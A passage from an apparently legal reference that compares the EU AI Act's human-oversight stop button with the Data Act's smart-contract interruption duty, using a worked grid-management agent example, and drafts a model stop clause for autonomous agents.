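|---|---|---|
| Unclear scope | This wording | Partly: the limits of the high-risk class are disputed too |
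| Undefined terms | This wording | Yes: the AI Act does not define "safe state" or "similar procedure" |
| No harmonised standards | This wording, until standards exist | Yes, until the standard on human oversight is ready |
| Vague conformity assessment | This wording | No: the AI Act sets out the procedure |
| Conflict with public blockchains | Any stop duty that covers them | Rarely: a provider or deployer normally controls the system |
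| Few uses and immature technology | Any detailed stop duty, for now | Partly: it fits autonomous agents better than established uses such as credit scoring |
| Authorities without expertise | Any stop duty they must enforce, for now | Probably, at first |

The drafting problems cannot explain why the Commission treated the two provisions so differently. The AI Act has most of the same problems, but there the Commission proposed more time. It could have postponed Article 36 too, or asked the legislature to define its terms.

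The objection about public blockchains hardly applies to the AI Act's stop button. The network company can cut off the grid agent because it controls the gateway to the batteries and heat pumps. An agent that ran on thousands of independent computers and paid its own bills would be harder to stop. But it would be just as hard to identify a provider or deployer for it, so nobody could enforce several of the Act's duties, including the stop button.

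The argument that the technology is immature is more relevant to agents, because few companies have much experience letting one run part of an electricity network. A legislator could reasonably fear choosing the wrong mechanism. The stop-button provision largely avoids that risk because it leaves the choice of mechanism open, whereas the interruption provision requires internal functions. So even the concern about locking in technical choices is partly an objection to the wording of Article 36.

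The best reason for treating the provisions differently is that those harmed by a smart contract are more likely to have had a chance to negotiate a way to stop it than those harmed by an AI system. The Commission only hints at this when it says that market actors are better placed to develop solutions. If the data-purchase contract pays for corrupted readings, the loss falls mainly on a company that could have insisted on a way to pause it when buying the application. If the grid agent turns off the heating in a care home, the residents suffer, and they had no say in the agent's design. Leaving the stop to negotiation is therefore much easier to defend for the contract than for the agent.

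That reason has limits. A small firm may have to accept whatever application the vendor offers. A data contract can also harm outsiders, for example if the supplier's batches contain households' names and addresses and nobody can stop the deliveries.

### What would still bind the parties

If Article 36 were repealed, the data-sharing agreement and national contract law would still govern dealings between the network company and its supplier. The agreement could allow either party to suspend performance, and the company could claim back money it had paid for unusable readings. The Data Act's fairness check on imposed terms would also remain.

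Article 33, which covers the interoperability of tools such as smart contracts in data spaces, would also remain. If the readings contained personal data, the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, would still require the companies responsible to protect that data. A supplier that kept disclosing household names could not use its software's lack of a pause function as an excuse.

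None of these rules would require the vendor to build a stop function. That matters most on a public ledger. A court could order the supplier to return €200, but if the contract has no stop function, nobody could carry out an order to halt it, even though the parties would have the right to stop it.

The stop-button provision would not fill the gap, because halting the grid agent does not stop the contract's payments, and Article 14 is not aimed at purely financial losses.

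The network company can protect itself by writing the pause into its purchase contract with the vendor, along with the same tests it would expect under Article 36, because the contract would still bind the vendor after a repeal.

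## Drafting a stop duty for an autonomous agent

Anyone drafting a law or contract that requires autonomous agents to be stoppable has at least eight choices to make. The AI Act and the Data Act differ on most of them, and neither act's stop duty mentions agents.

| Drafting choice | Stop-button provision (AI Act) | Interruption provision (Data Act) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Who bears the duty | The provider builds the stop; the deployer assigns the overseer and suspends use | One vendor or, failing that, one professional who deploys contracts for others |
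| 2. Mechanism or result | A result, reached by a stop button or similar procedure | Internal functions for interruption |
| 3. Unilateral or agreed | The overseer decides alone | By mutual consent, according to a recital |
| 4. What stops | The system | Transactions and the contract's operation |
| 5. Safe state | Required but undefined | No end state prescribed |
| 6. Trigger | A person | Unspecified |
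| 7. Time limit | None | None |
| 8. Afterwards | Logs, and notice to the provider and the authority | An archive of data, logic and code |

### Who bears the duty

The Data Act places the duty on one seller, which simplifies enforcement because the buyer and the authority know which company to pursue if the stop is missing. But the seller of an agent rarely controls everything the stop has to reach. The grid agent's provider can write the halt command, but the network company issues the credentials for the batteries and employs the engineer. The AI Act's division of duties fits that situation better, although each company can blame the other when a stop fails.

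EU law on algorithmic trading, in which software sends orders to exchanges without a person approving each one, puts the stop duty on the software's user. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* requires an investment firm to have a "kill functionality" that can cancel its pending orders. The firm remains fully responsible even if it buys the software from someone else, and it must know enough about that software to comply. A similar rule for agents would give the network company a good reason to test the stop before buying, but it would be harsh on a small business that subscribes to a general-purpose agent it cannot inspect.

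The trading rules also require stops outside the firm. A broker that lets clients trade through its own connection must be able to stop their orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires the exchange to have a kill functionality too, so that it can cancel a member's pending orders on specified grounds, such as when the member asks because it is technically unable to delete them itself.

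The equivalent for agents would be a duty on whoever runs the gateway. An outside company that relayed the grid agent's commands to the heat pumps could cut the agent off when the control room lost its own connection. That company may know nothing about the transformer, so it should act only on request or on listed grounds, as an exchange does.

For most agents, the provider should have to build the stop and the deployer should have to keep it working and use it. A gateway duty is worth adding where a failure could injure people.

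### A mechanism or a result

The Data Act's approach is easy to check because a reviewer can read the code and see whether the stop function exists. But it suits agents badly, because a stop inside an agent can fail along with it and agents' designs change quickly. A clause that required a switch in "the agent's main loop" would miss much of a product redesigned a year later as a dozen cooperating agents on several companies' servers.

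A duty to achieve a result lasts longer but leaves more room for dispute. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which helps coordinate financial supervision in the EU, dealt with this problem when trading firms wanted to know whether they had to connect all their systems so that one button could cancel every order. ESMA answered in *Kill functionality* (2017) that they do not, because a combination of procedures and switches is enough. But "a single decision of the investment firm" must be able to withdraw all orders, or any subset of them, immediately.

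That test rules out a stop that needs three departments to agree, but it does not prescribe a technical design. In the grid example, the main agent, the subordinate agent and the command queue could each have a separate switch, as long as the engineer could operate all of them with one decision. The engineer should also be able to stop the subordinate agent alone, so that the batteries can keep supporting the transformer while someone investigates the heat pumps.

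### Who may decide to stop

The AI Act lets the overseer act alone, which is the only workable rule for an agent that sends a command every second. The Data Act requires mutual consent, which protects the other party to a deal, who may lose money when the program stops. A drafter can get both advantages by letting the deployer halt its own agent at any time and having the contract determine what the deployer then owes.

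The European Law Institute, an association that drafts model laws, focuses on control before an agent acts. Its model rules on digital assistants, adopted in April 2025, cover AI systems that help consumers make contracts. According to the institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025), Article 6 requires the supplier to build in a confirmation or objection model, or to let consumers opt out entirely. As the names suggest, an assistant would wait for approval under the first model and go ahead unless the consumer objected under the second. Article 22 limits how far the consumer is bound by the assistant's actions when the assistant departs from reasonable expectations.

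The rules are not law, and two speakers at the institute's launch event criticised them. Sophia Tang, a law professor at Wuhan University, was concerned about fairness to traders when an assistant behaves unpredictably, and thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer, a European Commission official, warned that the obligations in some provisions could be too rigid and hold back innovation.

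Nobody can confirm 60 commands a minute, but the objection model could work for the grid agent. Its five-minute queue already gives the engineer time to object. The control room could show the queued commands in groups, such as "turn down 120 heat pumps in the northern district", and let the engineer cancel a group before it goes out. However, the queue means every command rests on a forecast at least five minutes old. An objection period also helps only while someone is watching, so it can supplement a stop but not replace it.

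Companies that would rather put such rules in a contract may soon have standard terms to copy. The European Law Institute (ELI) and the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) are drafting them for dealings between businesses and with consumers. The project is due to end in March 2027, according to *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting and Digital Assistants*.

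### What has to stop

A stop duty for an agent can apply to the program, its authority to act or its pending actions. The AI Act's term "system" is broad enough to cover all three, but a provider could argue that the system has halted once the program stops, even if 300 commands are still queued. The Data Act is more precise about transactions, but it was designed for a program whose transactions the parties know in advance.

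Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589 specifies which pending actions the kill functionality must be able to cancel. In an emergency, the firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its "unexecuted orders" on every trading venue it uses, including those from individual traders, trading desks and clients. It must also be able to identify which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. The European Commission explains in a recital that orders cannot be withdrawn effectively without this information.

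Article 12 states clearly what a firm must cancel, and an assessor can check compliance by counting the orders left on the exchange. But cancelling orders does not prevent an algorithm from sending new ones or reverse completed trades. A kill functionality could not have undone any of Knight Capital's four million trades. The regulation therefore has separate rules in Article 14 on shutting the algorithm down and managing the positions it leaves behind.

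Cancellation is also a better default for share orders than for some agent actions. A firm that cancels an unexecuted order usually ends up where it was before placing it. But if the grid agent has told 500 batteries to charge and the command to stop is still in the queue, cancelling the queue leaves the batteries drawing power into the evening peak. A duty for agents should therefore require the deployer to deal with each kind of pending action, which won't always mean cancelling it.

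One advantage of withdrawing the agent's authority is that the deployer doesn't need to understand the software to do it. The network company can revoke the agent's credentials even if nobody can explain the program's behaviour. But withdrawing authority alone leaves the program running, so the duty should cover all three objects. It should also borrow the tracing requirement. If each command carried the identity of the agent that issued it, the engineer could cancel the subordinate agent's commands without affecting the others.

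### The state after the stop

The AI Act does not define the safe state, so the same provision can cover an insulin pump and a transformer, but an assessor has no agreed state to test against. The Data Act avoids this problem by prescribing no end state, which is tolerable for a data purchase but not for an agent that can leave strangers without heating.

A legislator can name the harm to avoid and require each deployer to write down how it will avoid it, since no law can list a safe state for every agent. The trading regulation comes close to this. A firm must be able to shut an algorithm down "without creating disorderly trading conditions", so the test covers the effect on the market as well as on the firm. The firm must document its arrangements for disruptions, including the loss of staff, suppliers or data centres, and test them every year.

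If each deployment had a written plan, the network company could follow the four-step procedure for specifying a safe state and enter its own transformer limit and list of care homes. But a deployer might write a plan that suits its budget, so the law still needs a general standard that lets an authority reject a plan that protects the transformer by leaving households without heat.

### Automatic limits

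Under the AI Act, a person triggers the stop, which makes that person answerable and lets them take account of facts the software does not have. The Data Act does not specify who or what must trigger a stop, so the parties are free to let software do it. Since people often notice faults late, an agent that acts every second needs automatic limits as well.

Before an algorithm goes live, a trading firm must set limits on the value and number of its orders. Controls must block any order whose price or size is outside the permitted range. A counter tracks how often a strategy has run, and after a set number of repetitions the system must be disabled automatically until a designated employee turns it back on. Monitoring software must raise an alert within five seconds of the event that triggers it.

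One useful limit would switch the grid agent to the fallback schedule if its estimate of the current load differed from an independent meter's reading by more than 1 MW for two minutes. In the earlier example of a mild evening with corrupted readings, the engineer took 25 minutes to notice the fault and decide to stop the agent, and the faulty commands cost €3,020. With the automatic limit, the agent would send 130 faulty commands over two minutes and ten seconds, at a cost of €260.

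If the limit saves €2,760 for each real fault and each needless switch to the schedule costs €150, it would be worthwhile with up to 18 false alarms for every real fault. On a very cold evening, the acceptable number of false alarms could be much lower, because the fallback schedule might leave the transformer overloaded. A limit should therefore halt the agent only where the fallback is safer than letting the agent continue. In other cases, it should block the individual command or alert the engineer.

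Singapore's official framework for agents also starts with limits. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, announced it on 22 January 2026. Her ministry, MDDI, presents it as guidance on deploying agents responsibly in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists four parts: assessing and bounding risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, technical controls, and end-user responsibility.

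Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* reports that compliance with the framework is voluntary, though organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. The framework therefore cannot itself impose a legal duty to provide a stop, but a customer could make compliance with it a term of the purchase contract.

### Deadlines

Neither EU provision sets a time limit for the stop. This lets them apply to very different systems, but a provider can call almost any halting time compliant. The trading regulation requires cancellation "immediately" and sets a numerical time limit only for alerts.

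A single statutory time limit for stopping would work badly for agents. Ten seconds is reasonable for the grid agent, which sends ten commands in that time, but an agent that sends 1,000 commands a second would send 10,000. For an agent that negotiates office leases over several weeks, a ten-second limit would add expense but hardly any safety.

A better duty would require the deployer to state a time limit for each deployment and to meet it. The exposure formula can help to set the limit. The deployer should state separately how long the agent takes to halt and how long its surroundings take to reach the safe state. The test thresholds for the grid agent were ten seconds to halt and two minutes for its surroundings to reach the safe state.

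A drafter could also limit how long a stop may last. The Data Act allows an open-ended pause, which one party could use to stall a deal. An agent should not have to restart just because a time limit has expired, so any limit belongs in the contract between the parties.

### Records, notice and restart

An agent needs both the logs that the AI Act requires and an archive like the Data Act's, because the logs may record what the agent did but not which version of its instructions it was following. Neither regulation expressly requires the person who stops a system to tell the companies dealing with it that it has stopped, or specifies who may restart it.

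A stop also leaves open whether the deployer is bound by what the agent has already agreed to. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in July 2024, addresses this question but has no legal force until a state enacts it. Under Article 7 (UNCITRAL, 2025), an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. An unexpected outcome alone does not change this. Article 8, which is optional, prevents the other party from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The Model Law does not require human oversight and leaves rules on the design and operation of systems to other law, so it is compatible with a stop duty but does not create one.

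If the network company also let the grid agent rent batteries from their owners, the agent might agree to pay €9,000 for an evening that normally costs €90. Halting the agent would not cancel that agreement. Under Article 8, the company could probably escape it, because the owner should have realised that the price was a mistake. At €110, the owner would have no reason to suspect a mistake, so the company would have to pay.

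Notice strengthens the company's position on anything the agent does after the stop. An owner who knows that the company has halted its agent can hardly claim to think that the company expects the agent to place a new order. The companies could go further and use their freedom under Article 7 to agree in their contract that an order counts as the company's only if it carries a credential the company has not revoked. Withdrawing the agent's authority would then have a legal effect as well as a technical one.

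Suppliers who receive a notice also learn that the company is in difficulty, and some might raise their prices. The notice should therefore go only to those whose dealings the stop affects, and it need not give the reason for the stop.

The trading rule that a designated employee must re-enable a disabled system is a sensible model for restarts. It prevents monitoring software from restarting the agent and makes one person responsible for checking that the fault is gone. Requiring a full diagnosis first would be too strict, because homes get colder while the fallback schedule runs. The employee could restart the agent in a restricted mode, perhaps controlling only batteries, and record why that was safe.

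### A model clause

The following clause is this reference's own and does not come from any law. It uses "provider" and "deployer" as the AI Act does.

> 1. The provider shall build, and the deployer shall maintain, a means for one authorised person to stop the agent, and any or all agents it has started, by a single decision and without the agent's cooperation.
> 2. Within the time stated in the stop plan, a stop shall:
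>    (a) block new actions and withdraw the agent's authority to act and spend;
>    (b) complete, cancel, hold or hand over each pending action, including payments through other software; and
>    (c) bring about the safe state described in the plan, which must cause no unacceptable harm through action or inaction.
> 3. The deployer shall adopt a stop plan for each deployment before use, and test it yearly and after every material change.
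> 4. The stop shall also operate automatically when the agent exceeds a limit set in the plan.
> 5. The deployer shall record every stop, promptly notify affected counterparties, and let only an authorised person restart the agent.
> 6. A stop does not by itself release any party from a contract.

### The clause applied to the grid agent

The engineer stops the agent at 6 pm on a cold evening. With the figures from the earlier examples in its stop plan, the network company would have to achieve the following:

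| Time | What happens | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 6 pm | One decision by the engineer starts the whole procedure | 1 |
| Within 10 seconds | The gateway rejects commands from both agents, the company revokes their credentials, and the scheduler cancels up to 300 queued commands | 2(a), 2(b) |
| Within 10 seconds | The data-purchase contract pauses, so payments stop | 2(b) |
| By 6.02 pm | The fallback schedule keeps the load at or below 10 MW | 2(c) |
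| Soon afterwards | The control room tells the data supplier about the pause | 5 |
| 10 pm | The devices begin to return to normal over an hour, unless the engineer extends the schedule | 2(c) |

A provider whose button stopped only the main agent would breach paragraph 1, because the subordinate agent would keep controlling the heat pumps. The provider would also breach paragraph 2 if the queue then sent its remaining commands. Under the AI Act, the provider could at least argue that "the system" had come to a halt.

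The plan would also have to cover evenings when the unmanaged load is too high for the fallback schedule alone. A plan that left them out would not meet paragraph 2(c), even if the button worked.

Even with the clause, the data payments would resume at 8 pm, when the two-hour pause ends. The clause binds the provider and the deployer, not the supplier, and paragraph 6 preserves the supplier's rights. The company should therefore negotiate a longer pause before it adopts its stop plan.

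### Costs and objections

The provider would have to build a route that the agent cannot use for the fallback commands, and keep a list of every agent that the main agent starts. The network company would need an independent meter, a plan for each transformer, staff who can run the schedule, and a yearly test. It would also have to pay for needless stops.

If the plan and the tests hypothetically cost €20,000 a year and a new transformer cost €500,000, the clause would have to reduce the yearly chance of losing the transformer by four percentage points to pay for itself in equipment alone. Few transformers are likely to be at that much risk, so the case for the clause depends mainly on protecting people who would lose their heating or the use of medical equipment in a power cut. For an agent that can only waste its owner's money, the clause would often cost too much.

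One objection is that the clause is too broad, since as written it would apply even to an agent that orders printer paper. A legislator could confine it to agents that can injure people or cause damage that is hard to reverse, and let contracts govern the rest. But providers would then dispute which agents those are, as they already dispute the limits of the AI Act's high-risk class.

Critics could also object that the duty's terms are undefined, a complaint the Commission made about the Data Act's smart contract duty when it proposed repealing it. "Unacceptable harm" and "material change" are no more precise than the Data Act's "robustness". The stop plan partly addresses this complaint by turning the general terms into figures that an assessor can test. However, a deployer still would not know in advance whether an authority will accept those figures, and some authorities may lack the expertise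 to judge them.

Paragraph 4 creates a new way to attack the system. Someone who tampered with the independent meter could make the automatic limit halt an agent that was working properly, and could time this for the coldest evening of the year. Using two meters and halting the agent only when both readings conflict with its own would make this harder, but the agent would then keep running if one meter failed during a real fault. For each limit, the company would have to decide whether it was worse to halt the agent wrongly or to fail to halt it.

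Paragraph 6 may make people slower to stop an agent. An engineer who knows that a stop could require the company to compensate its suppliers may wait for more evidence while the agent keeps acting. Removing the paragraph would let a company escape a bad bargain by halting its agent, which would be unfair to the suppliers. A better draft would keep the paragraph and forbid the company from penalising an engineer who stops the agent in good faith.

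The most serious objection is that many agents could stop at once. The clause requires each deployer to plan for its own agent, but one faulty update could lead the operators of 200 similar transformers to press the button on the same evening. Each schedule might be safe for its own transformer, but if all the schedules ended at 10 pm, 300 MW of load would return to the wider grid within an hour, which no single deployer would have foreseen.

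The provider knows how many customers use the same version, so a legislator could require it to assign them different end times. Spreading the start of the releases over four hours would reduce the average return to about 60 MW an hour, but some homes would stay colder until nearly 3 am.
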